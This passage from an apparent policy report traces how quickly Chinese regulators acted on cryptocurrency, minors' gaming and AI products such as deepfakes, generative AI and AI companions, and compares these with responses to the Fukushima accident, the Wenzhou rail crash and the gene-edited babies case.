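On 21 June the central bank summoned five banks and the payment company Alipay. It told them to find the accounts of exchanges and dealers and cut off their payments, and it warned that speculation helped people move assets abroad illegally. It cited the notices of 2013 and 2017 as the legal basis, according to the People's Bank of China's *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*. Officials had enforced those notices loosely, but the leadership could still use them when it wanted action.

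Officials issued new national rules only after most of this had happened. The National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and ten other bodies signed a mining notice dated 3 September, day 105 after the committee's pledge. Ten bodies issued a trading notice on 15 September, day 117. The public saw neither until 24 September, when gov.cn, the central government's website, reported both. By then the trading notice had been in force for nine days, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's alert *China Intensifies Regulations on Cryptocurrency Trading and Mining* (2021).

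The mining notice banned new projects at once and left local governments to set timetables for closing existing ones. Its stated reasons were energy use, carbon emissions and the industry's small contribution to the economy. Local officials had a reason to comply this time, because Beijing would consider the ban on new mines when judging their record on saving energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). Enforcement was still under way in 2022, when Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission asked data centres to sign pledges by 25 June not to mine and threatened higher electricity prices for those that broke them.

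The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* declared all business activity in virtual currencies illegal. It gave the trigger as rising speculation and the gambling, fraud and money laundering that came with it. Agencies can't create new offences by notice, so they listed existing ones that cryptocurrency businesses might be committing, such as illegal fundraising and unauthorised securities offerings. The country's highest court, top prosecutors, police and foreign exchange regulator also signed the notice. It also covered overseas exchanges that served Chinese residents over the internet, which many customers had moved to after 2017, and exposed those exchanges' staff in China to liability.

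### Stablecoins and tokenised assets, 2025–26

Four years later, on 28 November 2025, the central bank convened 13 bodies and announced that cryptocurrency speculation had "resurged recently", according to the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* (2025). It was particularly worried about stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar, because issuers could not reliably identify customers, so users could launder money or move it out of the country.

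On 6 February 2026, 70 days after the meeting, eight agencies led by the central bank replaced the 2021 notice with a new one that took effect immediately. The State Council had approved it, and three more bodies, including the highest court, had agreed to the text, according to Conventus Law's *Virtual Currency Business Faces A New Round Of Sweeping Crackdowns* (2026). A surge in market discussion of virtual assets in the second half of 2025 prompted the new notice, according to Caixin's *China Reinforces Crypto Ban, Maps Rules for Real-World-Asset Tokens* (2026).

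Most of the wording came from the 2021 notice. *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, by the lawyers 廖 and 夏 (2026), traces the definition of virtual currency, the blanket ban on business activity and the treatment of mining to that notice. The new parts dealt with products that had become popular since then. Nobody may issue a yuan-pegged stablecoin outside China without approval, and companies may not turn real assets such as property or loans into tradable tokens inside China unless the authorities approve the infrastructure they use.

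The agencies also left a narrow legal route for Chinese companies, which can issue tokens abroad backed by domestic assets if they first file with the securities regulator. The regulator published guidelines for this on the same day. Zhou (2026), in *China clarifies oversight of virtual currency activities*, quotes the principle behind the route, "same business, same risks and same rules". After 12 years of adding prohibitions, regulators had begun to supervise some activities instead of banning them.

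Chinese authorities have continued to act on cryptocurrency since then. On 29 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee called for tougher action against officials who take bribes in cryptocurrency, but it added no new trading ban, according to ChinaTechNews' *China calls for tougher crackdown on crypto bribes, corruption* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a State Council regulation on cross-border gambling will require banks and payment companies to monitor suspicious virtual-currency activity, according to EconoTimes' *China Regulation Covers Virtual-Currency Use in Cross-Border Gambling From Jan. 1, 2027* (2026).

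### Games: from a system nobody checked to 90 minutes a day

The limits on minors' gaming began with a weak control. In April 2007 eight agencies ordered companies to install an "anti-addiction system" by July. It halved the points and rewards a minor earned after three hours of play in a day and cut them to zero after five. But companies had no dependable way to check ages, and a child could register with an adult's identity number.

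Ten years later, in July 2017, Tencent, the largest Chinese games company, set its own limits after the People's Daily criticised its game Honor of Kings. It restricted players under 12 to one hour a day and older minors to two, although the state had issued no new rule.

At the end of March 2018 the regulator stopped approving new games, which need a licence before a company can charge for them. The freeze probably started as a side effect of a government reorganisation that put the publishing regulator under the Party's Propaganda Department. Officials never formally announced it. It lasted until late December, when the regulator published a first list of 80 approved games. Companies could keep running the games they already had, so the freeze slowed their revenue growth but did not limit how long children played.

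In August that year Xi Jinping called for action on short-sightedness among children. State media published his instruction on 28 August, and two days later eight agencies led by the Education Ministry issued a plan to prevent it. The plan told the publishing regulator to control the total number of online games, limit new ones and restrict minors' playing time, but it didn't specify a number of hours. Tencent's shares fell by about 5 percent the next day. Eight agencies could hardly have drafted and agreed on a plan in two days, so Xi's instruction must have come near the end of the process.

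Numerical limits came 421 days later, in a notice dated 25 October 2019. The National Press and Publication Administration limited players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and barred them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. It barred children under 8 from spending money on games and capped monthly spending at 200 yuan for players aged 8 to 15 and 400 yuan for those aged 16 and 17. The limits took effect on 1 November, but the public learned of the notice only on 5 November. Companies had two months to register all existing players under their real names.

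### One hour on Fridays, weekends and holidays

On 3 August 2021, ten days after the tutoring ban, an article in the Economic Information Daily, a newspaper run by the state news agency Xinhua, called online games "spiritual opium". Tencent's shares fell by more than 10 percent during the day. The newspaper took the article down within hours and later reposted it without the phrase. Tencent announced the same day that it would cut minors' playing time to one hour on ordinary days and two on holidays.

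On 30 August, day 27, the state went further: the publishing administration ordered companies to let minors play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. This cut the maximum in an ordinary week from ten and a half hours to three. The notice took effect two days later, on 1 September. On 8 September, officials from several agencies summoned Tencent and its rival NetEase and told them to enforce the limits strictly.

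The newspaper article probably didn't cause the limit that followed 27 days later. Xi had raised minors' addiction to games with political advisers in March, and the legislature had already revised the law on protecting minors to require companies to limit their playing time from 1 June. Regulators had also stopped approving new games in late July, before the article appeared, and did not resume until April 2022. The softened repost suggests that someone thought the newspaper had gone too far, perhaps because of the market reaction. The article's main effect was most likely to alert investors to a tightening that was already under way.

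### Why some later steps came faster

The table shows the date on each notice, how many bodies signed it and how long companies had before it applied to them.

| Step | Date on notice | Made public | Signatories | Time companies had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin: banks and payment companies | 3 December 2013 | 5 December 2013 | 5 | None; a later order gave payment companies 46 days |
| Coin offerings and exchanges | 4 September 2017 | Same day | 7 | None for offerings; up to 57 days for exchanges |
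| Mining | 3 September 2021 | 24 September 2021 | 11 | None for new mines; local timetables for existing ones |
| All trading services | 15 September 2021 | 24 September 2021 | 10 | None |
| Stablecoins and tokenised assets | 6 February 2026 | Same day | 8 | None |
| Games: 90 minutes a day | 25 October 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 1 | 7 days from the notice's date; two months to register existing players |
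| Games: one hour on set days | 30 August 2021 | Same day | 1 | 2 days |

Regulators could tighten the gaming limit in two days because companies already had the means to enforce it. By mid-2021 the publishing administration was running a national system that checked each player's name and identity number, and it had told companies to connect their games to it. Companies could therefore identify minors' accounts and log them out after a set time, so moving from 90 minutes a day to one hour on certain evenings meant changing a setting. In 2019, by contrast, companies first had to identify their players.

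With cryptocurrency, officials could reuse definitions and agencies more easily than technology. The central bank could summon banks in June 2021 without writing anything new, and the drafters of the 2026 notice could copy most of the old one. Even so, the notices did not come steadily faster. Officials issued them 61 days after the first official warning in 2017, 117 days after the cabinet committee's pledge in 2021 and 70 days after the joint meeting in 2025, though these starting points aren't strictly comparable.

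The number of signatories probably explains much of the difference. The publishing administration could change the gaming limit by itself, while each cryptocurrency notice needed the agreement of five to eleven bodies. Regulators also had something new to classify in each cryptocurrency round. The time given to companies did fall, from weeks in 2013 and 2017 to nothing in 2021 and 2026, partly because domestic exchanges had already closed and few legal businesses were left to wind down.

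Repeated restrictions can also mean that earlier ones failed. The 2017 ban on coin offerings and the 2026 rules on tokenised assets each dealt with something new, but the 2021 trading notice targeted the same speculation that officials had tried to cut off from the banks in 2013 and from the exchanges in 2017. In 2025, four years after the total ban, the central bank acknowledged that speculation had "resurged". An estimate by the analytics company Chainalysis suggests that $104 billion in stablecoin payments has moved outside regulated firms, as International Business Times' *China's Crypto Ban Pushed $104 Billion in Stablecoin Payments Outside Regulated Firms* (2026) reported. Mining also continues, and a State Council report on financial work since October 2025 still lists efforts to curb it, according to EconoTimes' *China's State Council Details Oversight of Tokenization, Virtual Currencies*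 (2026).

The 2021 gaming notice cut minors' permitted hours by more than two thirds, less than two years after the first limit, so officials evidently did not think 90 minutes a day had solved the problem. Children could still get around the stricter limit by borrowing or renting an adult's account.

This suggests that officials could probably quickly tighten limits on a chatbot that has filed with the CAC and checks its users' ages, or on AI companions, where rules for minors already exist. A first restriction on AI agents would be more like the 2017 restriction on coin offerings, when officials needed most of two months to work out what they were dealing with.

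### The draft on game spending

The regulator had all these advantages in December 2023 and still had to retreat. On 22 December the publishing administration released draft rules for online games for a month of public comment. The rules would have required companies to cap how much any player could add to an account, and banned rewards for logging in daily, spending for the first time or spending several times in a row. Many free games make their money through such rewards.

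Tencent's shares closed 12 percent lower in Hong Kong that day, and NetEase's fell by about a quarter. The two companies and other games companies together lost around $80 billion in market value. On 23 December, a Saturday, the administration said it would study the concerns and improve the draft. On 25 December it approved 105 new domestic games, a larger batch than usual, and described this as support for the industry. Reuters reported in early January that Feng Shixin, the Propaganda Department official who oversaw games, had lost his post. On 23 January 2024, the day after the comment period closed, the draft disappeared from the administration's website without any announcement that it had been withdrawn.

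Officials retreated partly because the 2023 draft covered adults, who provide nearly all the revenue. Limits on children had cost Tencent little, since the company said in August 2021 that players under 16 accounted for only 2.6 percent of its receipts from games in China. Falling share prices alone can't explain the retreat, because Tencent's shares had also dropped after the myopia plan in 2018 and the newspaper article in 2021, and officials had gone ahead both times.

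The draft was also badly timed. Ten days earlier, the Party's annual economic conference had told departments to be cautious about measures that would hold back growth. The publishing administration seems either to have misjudged this or to have finished a text it began in a different political climate. Either way, it acted within its own field without clear support from above, and it backed down within a day.

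The administration could easily withdraw the text because it had published only a draft and had nothing to repeal. By contrast, it had issued the 2021 limit as a notice with no comment period, and investors who disliked it had two days before it took effect.

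## Rules for deepfakes, generative AI and AI companions

The CAC's drafts on deepfakes, generative AI and AI companions (chatbots that play a friend, partner or relative) all became binding rules, unlike the games regulator's 2023 draft on spending. Officials pressured companies over deepfakes and generative AI well before those rules existed, through a summons and private instructions.

| Technology | Day 0 | First act | Draft | Dedicated binding rule | Full effect |
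|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | Zao's release, 30 August 2019 | Day 4: summons | Day 882 | Day 1,199 | Day 1,229 |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | By day 84: instructions to Tencent and Ant | Day 132 | Day 222 | Day 258 |
| AI companions | Draft, 27 December 2025, as there was no clear shock | None separate from the rule | Day 0 | Day 104 | Day 200 |

### Zao and the deepfake rules

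On 30 August 2019 the dating-app company Momo released Zao, which used a single uploaded photo to put a user's face on a film star's body. The app was an immediate hit. China Daily's *Experts* (2019) reported that its terms let the company use people's photos and videos worldwide, permanently and free of charge.

After users complained about the face-swapping app Zao, companies were the first to respond. By Sunday Zao had changed its user agreement (Zhang, 2019, *Chinese Celeb Deepfake App Zao Changes Rules*). The same day, links to the app stopped working on WeChat, Tencent's messaging service (Mo and Qian, 2019, *WeChat Blocks Viral Face-Swapping App Zao*).

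A regulator, probably MIIT, summoned Momo on Tuesday 3 September, day 4. CGTN's *Deepfake app ZAO incurs inquiry from Beijing* (2019) named the CAC as the agency responsible, but the post it quoted came from MIIT, and China Daily named only MIIT. The ministry told Momo to follow the rules on collecting personal data, revise its user agreements, assess the security of new technologies and stop fraudsters from exploiting the app. It acted under existing law, and none of the demands that China Daily listed would have closed the app.

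In late November 2019, about three months after Zao's release, the CAC and two other agencies issued the first new rules, which covered online audio and video and required labels on deepfakes from 1 January 2020. The CAC did not publish draft rules dedicated to "deep synthesis", the legal term for software that generates or alters text, images, audio or video, until January 2022. It issued the final rules on 11 December 2022, and they took effect on 10 January 2023. Services able to sway public opinion had to register their algorithms with the CAC, and the duties also covered companies that supplied the underlying technology, according to the law firm Han Kun.

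*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) attributes the rules to face-swap apps, investigative journalism and companies' efforts to shape the debate. Sheehan adds that Chinese academics, journalists and companies drew on foreign examples, including a deepfake video made by BuzzFeed News. This account suggests that Zao put deepfakes on the agenda but did not force a decision. Officials also had reason to wait, because the summons and the labelling duty had dealt with the immediate complaint, and the data security and personal information laws that the CAC later relied on took effect only in late 2021.

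The deep synthesis rules happened to cover text generation and to come into force 41 days after ChatGPT's release. When Chinese companies began building their own versions of ChatGPT, binding rules already applied to some of what those products did.

### ChatGPT and the generative AI measures

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, but people reached it through virtual private networks or dozens of small third-party programs inside WeChat. Regulators told Tencent and Ant not to give the public access to ChatGPT, directly or through third parties, according to The Business Post's *Don’t offer ChatGPT services* (2023), which relayed a Nikkei Asia report of 22 February. Companies also had to report to regulators before launching their own similar services. Tech Wire Asia's *China denies local tech giants the right to offer ChatGPT-like services* reported that Tencent suspended some of the programs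 under regulatory pressure.

Because this was window guidance, its exact date is unknown, but it came no later than day 84. That is much slower than the four days officials took to summon Momo. However, ChatGPT's release in San Francisco did not alarm officials in Beijing at first, so the time from alarm to instruction was probably shorter. The second instruction mattered more in the long run because it gave officials advance notice of every large Chinese chatbot before any chatbot rules existed.

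The CAC published its draft on 11 April 2023, day 132. Its leadership approved the measures on 23 May, less than two weeks after comments closed. The CAC published them 48 days later, on 10 July, with the agreement of six other agencies, and they took effect on 15 August.

Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, read the pace of the draft as evidence of China's determination to keep a tight rein on AI. That is a fair reading of the April text. The July text is much looser:

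| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Article 2: anyone developing or using generative AI products to serve the public | Article 2: services to the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Accuracy of output | Article 4: content must be true and accurate | Article 4: providers take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Article 7: providers must be able to guarantee that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Article 7: providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
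| Security assessment | Article 6: every public service, before launch | Article 17: only services that can shape opinion or mobilise people |
| Users' identity | Article 9: providers must ask for real identities | No such article |
| Banned output | Article 15: providers must retrain or otherwise fix the model within three months | Article 14: providers must fix it, with no deadline |
| Penalties not set by other laws | Article 20: warnings, suspension or termination, and fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Article 21: warnings and suspension; no fines or termination |

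The change on accuracy was the most important one for developers. Language models sometimes invent facts, so no company could have promised that everything its chatbot wrote was true. Taken literally, the draft would have put every provider in breach from its first day. The final version requires providers to make an effort to be accurate, and a company can document its effort. Training data raised the same problem, since nobody can guarantee that billions of web pages are accurate.

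The CAC did not relax its limits on political content. Article 4 of the text in the State Council's gazette still bans output that incites people to subvert state power or split the country, along with false and harmful information that other laws prohibit. The CAC gave way on demands that were technically impossible or commercially damaging, but it kept its focus on information control, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) had identified as a central goal of the draft and of the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

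No official document records who pressed for the changes. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* found the final language softer in several places, which lightened the burden on providers. Chinese companies and legal scholars had publicly criticised the draft, above all its demand for truthful output. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the state planning agency, the science ministry and MIIT, which all have a role in promoting economic or technological growth, co-signed the final measures. The planning agency signed second, after the CAC. It seems likely that companies and scholars supplied the arguments and that these agencies had enough influence to persuade the CAC, although some scholars see the leniency as a deliberate strategy for helping the industry.

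The measures were also incomplete when they took effect, because they told providers to uphold socialist core values without saying how to test for this. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity and AI security standards, supplied the tests for training data and outputs several months later, according to *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The CAC's later rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect together with their technical standard on 1 September 2025, but the CAC did not have a standard ready in time for its rules on AI companions.

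### Why Beijing regulated companions

No Chinese scandal comparable to Zao preceded the companion rules. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions often cited an American case, in which a Florida mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI in October 2024 after her son's suicide. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body listed addiction to human-like AI among the risks in its AI safety framework. The CAC published its draft on 27 December, 14 months after the lawsuit.

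When the CAC released the draft, Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published an official explanation. He cited the American lawsuits and an Italian penalty against the companion app Replika, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*. He also noted that the State Council's plan for spreading AI through the economy called for faster development of companion AI. So officials were encouraging the industry while restricting it.

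Chinese authorities also had domestic reasons for concern. Roeingh's *Love, Simulated* (2026) puts the Chinese companion market at roughly 50 billion yuan in 2025 and describes an 84-year-old woman in Hubei who spent ten hours a day with an AI character she had fallen in love with. It also cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20 percent showed signs of dependence on AI. But Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) describes the same result as relying on AI instead of thinking independently, which could mean using it for homework, so the survey is weak evidence of emotional attachment.

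Many Chinese users suspect another motive, raising the birth rate. A designer in Chengdu told Fu (2026), in *‘I still miss him’*, that Beijing bans any app that absorbs women so much that they don't have children. The falling birth rate may have made officials more receptive to the rules, but it does not explain them well, because the government promotes companion AI in its own plans and the final measures leave virtual partners legal for adults.

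### From draft to final measures

The CAC took comments until 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and issued the final measures with four other agencies on 10 April. The measures took effect on 15 July, which gave companies 96 days to prepare, compared with 36 days for the generative AI measures.

As in 2023, the final text dropped the requirements companies would have found hardest to meet. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), a newsletter from an AI safety organisation in Beijing, describes the changes. The draft covered any human-like AI that engaged in emotional interaction, a definition that could have included nearly every chatbot. Article 2 of the final measures covers only "continuous emotional interaction" and exempts tools such as work assistants and tutoring bots that don't provide it. The draft also required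 a human to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. Article 13 instead requires the provider to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

The companies' other big worry was a draft rule that barred them from training models on users' conversations without each user's separate consent. Most Chinese AI products collect such data unless the user opts out. In February, Singer and Sheehan had said this provision was especially likely to be softened. The final Article 16 requires separate consent only for sensitive personal information, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The CAC also dropped a ban on imitating elderly users' relatives.

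Protections for children, by contrast, became stricter. The draft would have let minors use companion services with a guardian's consent. Article 14 of the final measures bans virtual partners, virtual family members and similar relationships for everyone under 18, and it requires a guardian's consent before a child under 14 uses any other human-like service. The draft relied on warnings and suspension as penalties, and the final measures add fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) where a violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm.

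These fines are trivial for ByteDance or Alibaba. The power to suspend a service and the new security assessment matter far more. A provider must file the assessment before launching a companion feature and again when the service reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users.

### What the platforms closed

The largest companies removed their companion features before or on the day the measures took effect:

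| Service | What closed | When | What happened to users' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | User-built agents | 30 June | No archive reported |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Human-like and user-built agents, then all agent services | 10 and 15 July | Settings and past conversations inaccessible after shutdown |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Custom agents | 15 July | Read-only until 15 October |

NetEase also closed Miaoshi, its music service's companion app, on 14 July. An "agent" here means a chatbot persona with a fixed name, character and tone, such as a tutor or a boyfriend. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reported that Doubao told users on the night of Friday 3 July that it would remove its human-like personas, and that Qwen told its users the next morning. Doubao's users therefore had twelve days' notice and Qwen's had six. Tencent and NetEase had announced their closures in June, according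 to MLex's *China AI chat apps pull agent features ahead of emotional-companion rules* (2026).

Li Linlin, 24, told Fu that she had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years and cried for days after losing him. On the social platform Rednote, people mourned personas they had trained for years to speak like dead relatives. Some users tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old chats to other apps, and others organised calls to the authorities and the companies.

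The companies behind Doubao and Qwen have not published how many people lost a companion. Doubao had 382 million monthly users in May and Qwen had 167 million, but most of them may never have made a companion. The best available figure is from 2024, when ByteDance said Doubao's 26 million monthly users had created over 8 million agents. The Next Web's *Doubao's AI companions are gone* collected these numbers and reported that neither company let users move a character's accumulated memory to another product.

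Lv (2026), in *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*, reported that ByteDance and Alibaba told users to save important conversations with screenshots or exports. The Next Web wrote that the measures give people no right to take their data with them, but Latham & Watkins' summary of Article 16 includes a duty to let users copy their chat history. That duty began on 15 July, five days after Alibaba disabled its human-like personas.

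The measures did not require any of these closures for adults. ByteDance sent Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, where they could build a new character from scratch, and analysts told Lv that other companies might also move risky features into standalone apps. This makes commercial sense, because suspending a companion app with about 4 million monthly users would hurt ByteDance much less than suspending Doubao, one of the country's most popular apps. Compliance may not have been the only motive. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) cites an industry commentator who said the companies were also cutting investment in a feature with limited commercial prospects.

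### What remained vague

The companies had to decide for themselves what "sustained emotional interaction" meant. According to Lv, regulators had not published the detailed standards and implementation plans when the measures took effect. TC260 had asked for proposals for a standard by February, so officials knew about the gap.

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on TC260, had proposed a test for emotional interaction, according to Singer and Sheehan. An exchange would qualify if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, what it recognises affects its replies, and it writes in a structured, empathetic style. A tutoring bot that notices a pupil is frustrated and offers an easier problem would meet the first two and so count as engaging in emotional interaction, even though the final measures generally exempt education. People could still dispute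 whether the interaction was "sustained", and neither the measures nor Hong's criteria settle that.

Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin, writing in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal in 2026, raise two other problems. The measures don't clearly separate the duties of companies that run a service from those of companies that supply its technology. The measures also define vulnerable users mainly by age, so an adult in a mental health crisis has no special status until the system detects an emergency.

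Age checks were also loose. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the measures took effect, described age verification as something the platform "may" require, according to Just Security. Once switched on, the app's mode for minors offered only four characters, all teachers or homework helpers. But a child could avoid it by registering with an adult's phone number or identity number, as children do to get around gaming limits. Smaller companion apps kept running, so some users of the closed services could move to companies with less to lose.

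### The 2026 campaign

While companies were preparing for the companion measures, the CAC was enforcing existing rules against many of the same products. On 30 April 2026 it launched a four-month campaign against AI misuse, its second in two years. The first phase checked whether companies had filed their models, reviewed content adequately, handled training data safely and labelled AI-generated material, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports that the CAC also targeted false information, harm to minors and what it called "digital swill", low-grade AI content with muddled logic and harmful values.

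On 6 July the CAC announced first-phase results involving the model developers Huawei, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiyu, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 2 September it had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts and more than 2,400 websites and apps. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) says some of the penalised platforms hosted AI agents with sexually explicit profiles or dialogue. Shanghai's internet regulator had announced on 26 June, 19 days before the companion measures took effect, that it had removed more than 14,000 non-compliant agents.

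The regulator's totals measure its activity. They don't show how much unlawful content remained, or how many of the 5.61 million items were serious. They are also hard to compare across years. The CAC dealt with over 3,500 AI products in the first months of its 2025 campaign, according to The Star's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), but "products" and "websites and apps" may not be the same category.

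The campaign is better evidence of what the CAC can do without legislating. Using rules from 2023 and 2025, it inspected the country's leading model developers and made app stores recheck software they had already approved. The CAC could probably do the same after an incident if the product involved was a public service that had skipped a filing, lacked labels or produced banned content. But it took 67 days from the launch for the first results to be published. No single event seems to have set the start date, so the campaign can't show how fast the CAC would launch one in an emergency.

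### Models that the public can't use

The deep synthesis, generative AI and companion rules all apply to services that companies offer to the public. Article 2 of the generative AI measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. Latham & Watkins expects the companion measures to exempt internal use and research too, because neither is offered to the public.

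The three rules do cover some aspects of training. A company that offers a public chatbot must obtain its training data lawfully and work to improve the data's quality, and the campaign checked this. But these duties arise from offering the service. If a developer trains a powerful model and uses it only among its own staff, none of the three rules requires a security assessment, however dangerous the model is, though other laws on cybersecurity and data would still apply.

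In spring 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued separate measures that do cover research. Universities, research institutes and companies must set up committees to review AI projects with ethical risks before they begin. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts. An institution can have its own committee do the first review or pay an outside centre to do it, so for most projects the CAC would not see the model before training starts.

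## Responses to accidents and scandals in other technologies

None of the events that preceded the CAC's AI rules was a disaster in China. A serious AI incident would probably look more like a nuclear accident, a train crash or a medical scandal. Chinese authorities responded to one of each between 2011 and 2018, each time imposing their first restriction within 18 days. Facial recognition caused public controversy from 2019 but no single catastrophe, and national authorities took almost two years to restrict it.

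### Nuclear power after Fukushima

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 led to meltdowns in three reactors at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. China was building 25 reactors at the time. Its nuclear regulator began nationwide radiation monitoring on 12 March, but officials at first said the accident would not affect the country's nuclear plans, according to the construction magazine ENR's *Fallout From Japanese Disaster*.

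Chinese authorities changed course on 16 March 2011, five days after the Fukushima accident began, at a meeting chaired by Premier Wen Jiabao. The State Council ordered immediate safety checks of all nuclear facilities and a review of every plant under construction against the most advanced standards. It also suspended approvals of new projects, including those where preliminary work had begun, until it approved a nuclear safety plan. The official statement, in Beijing Review's *China Suspends Approvals for New Nuclear Plants* (2011), said that all of China's operating reactors were safe and that the leak did not threaten public health in China.

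Existing reactors kept generating power during the suspension, and work continued on the 25 units already approved, according to World Nuclear News' *China's emerging nuclear power policy*. The State Council had threatened to stop construction at any plant that failed the review, but inspectors found no major breaches, according to the Belfer Center's *China's nuclear energy industry one year after Fukushima*.

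The suspension continued after a clean inspection because the nuclear regulator still had to write a safety plan and the state planning agency had to revise its targets for nuclear power. The regulator submitted its inspection report and plan by the end of 2011. On 8 February 2012, day 334, the State Council unexpectedly approved neither and asked for changes. The regulator published a draft safety plan in June, according to *China moves to strengthen nuclear safety standards* by the NRDC, an American environmental group.

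The State Council passed the plans on 24 October 2012, as Xinhua's *China passes plans on nuclear power safety* (2012) reported. That was day 593, so lifting the suspension took more than a hundred times as long as imposing it. The approval allowed only reactors that met the newer Generation III safety standards, and only a few projects on the coast before 2015. Before the accident, some officials had talked of as many as 40 projects in the five years to 2015, and at least seven inland provinces had applied to host plants, according to *China to resume construction of nuclear plants* (Lan, 2012).

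The industry took much longer to return to its old pace. In February 2015 the government approved two reactors at Hongyanhe in the north-east, which World Nuclear News' *China resumes new reactor approvals* called the first approval in four years. The State Council approved no reactors in six of the eight years from 2011 to 2018, but it approved at least ten in each year from 2022 to 2025. Fukushima doesn't explain all of this delay, because growth in electricity demand also slowed in the mid-2010s and China's first Generation III reactors ran years late. The legislature passed a Nuclear Safety Law on 1 September 2017, 2,366 days after the Fukushima accident began.

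### The Wenzhou rail crash

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of a stalled train near the eastern city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people and injuring 172. The authorities sacked three middle-ranking railway officials the next day. By 26 July the railway minister, Sheng Guangzu, had apologised and ordered a two-month safety campaign, according to China Daily's *China launches 2-month train safety campaign* (2011).

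Officials also tried to control the news. The Party's Central Propaganda Department told journalists to avoid hard questions and report moving stories, such as people donating blood. Many newspapers ignored these instructions, and millions of people vented their anger on the microblog service Sina Weibo, according to China Media Project's *Bloody GDP* (2011). On the night of 29 July, day 6, officials issued a stricter notice ordering all media to cool their coverage immediately. China Media Project's *Chinese media muzzled after day of glory* (2011) shows three pages that the newspaper Chinese Business View had to drop. The Beijing News could not run an interview with an engineer on the official inquiry team, who said he had not visited the site and did not expect to.

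The press restrictions came 12 days before the main restrictions on the railways. On 10 August, day 18, the State Council halted approvals of new railway projects, ordered safety checks on high-speed lines and required new lines to open at lower speeds, as Xinhua's *China orders safety checks on high-speed rails, slower speeds* (2011) reported. Approved projects that had not started construction had to undergo another safety assessment. Wang's *Bullet trains told to reduce speed* (2011) reported that trains designed for 350 kilometres an hour would run at 300, those designed for 250 would run at 200, and lines that the ministry had upgraded to 200 would drop to 160.

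The first of these cuts was mostly in place before the crash. Sheng had become minister in February, after his predecessor came under investigation for corruption, and had capped most of the fastest trains at 300 km/h from 1 July, 22 days before the crash. Caixin's *It's a Bird, It's a Plane, It's China's Bullet Train* (2017) reports that the cap exempted only the Beijing–Tianjin line, which the authorities included after the crash. The cuts to slower trains also came after the crash.

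The railway ministry's financial problems also make it hard to tell how much the crash slowed construction. Work on some lines stopped because of a funding shortage, according to *Railway construction getting back on track* (Xin, 2012), and the ministry's debts had reached about 60 percent of its assets. The crash probably made these problems worse. Yang and Cao (2012) write in *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?* that it cast doubt on the ministry's ability to repay. According to China Daily's *Rail cautiously gains speed* (2012), railway investment in the first four months of 2012 was 48.3 percent lower than a year earlier, and in May the ministry cut the length of high-speed line it planned to open that year from 3,500 to 2,322 kilometres.

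The official inquiry reported in the last week of 2011 and blamed flawed signalling equipment and poor management. The authorities punished 54 people. The government admitted that it had expanded the network too quickly but kept its high-speed rail strategy. It is unclear when approvals resumed, but construction was moving again by July 2012. *China to build more high-speed railways* (Han, 2012) reported that by 2 October, day 437, the State Council had approved a transport plan that included about 18,000 kilometres of high-speed line by the end of 2015. Trains returned to 350 kilometres an hour on the Beijing–Shanghai line on 21 September 2017, day 2,252 (Xinhua, *China begins to restore 350 kmh bullet train*, 2017), but only the newest trains could run that fast.

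### He Jiankui and the gene-edited babies

On 26 November 2018 news spread in China that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had altered the genes of twin girls as embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at chosen points, to disable a gene that helps HIV enter human cells. Leading specialists, gathering in Hong Kong for an international summit on human genome editing, condemned him.

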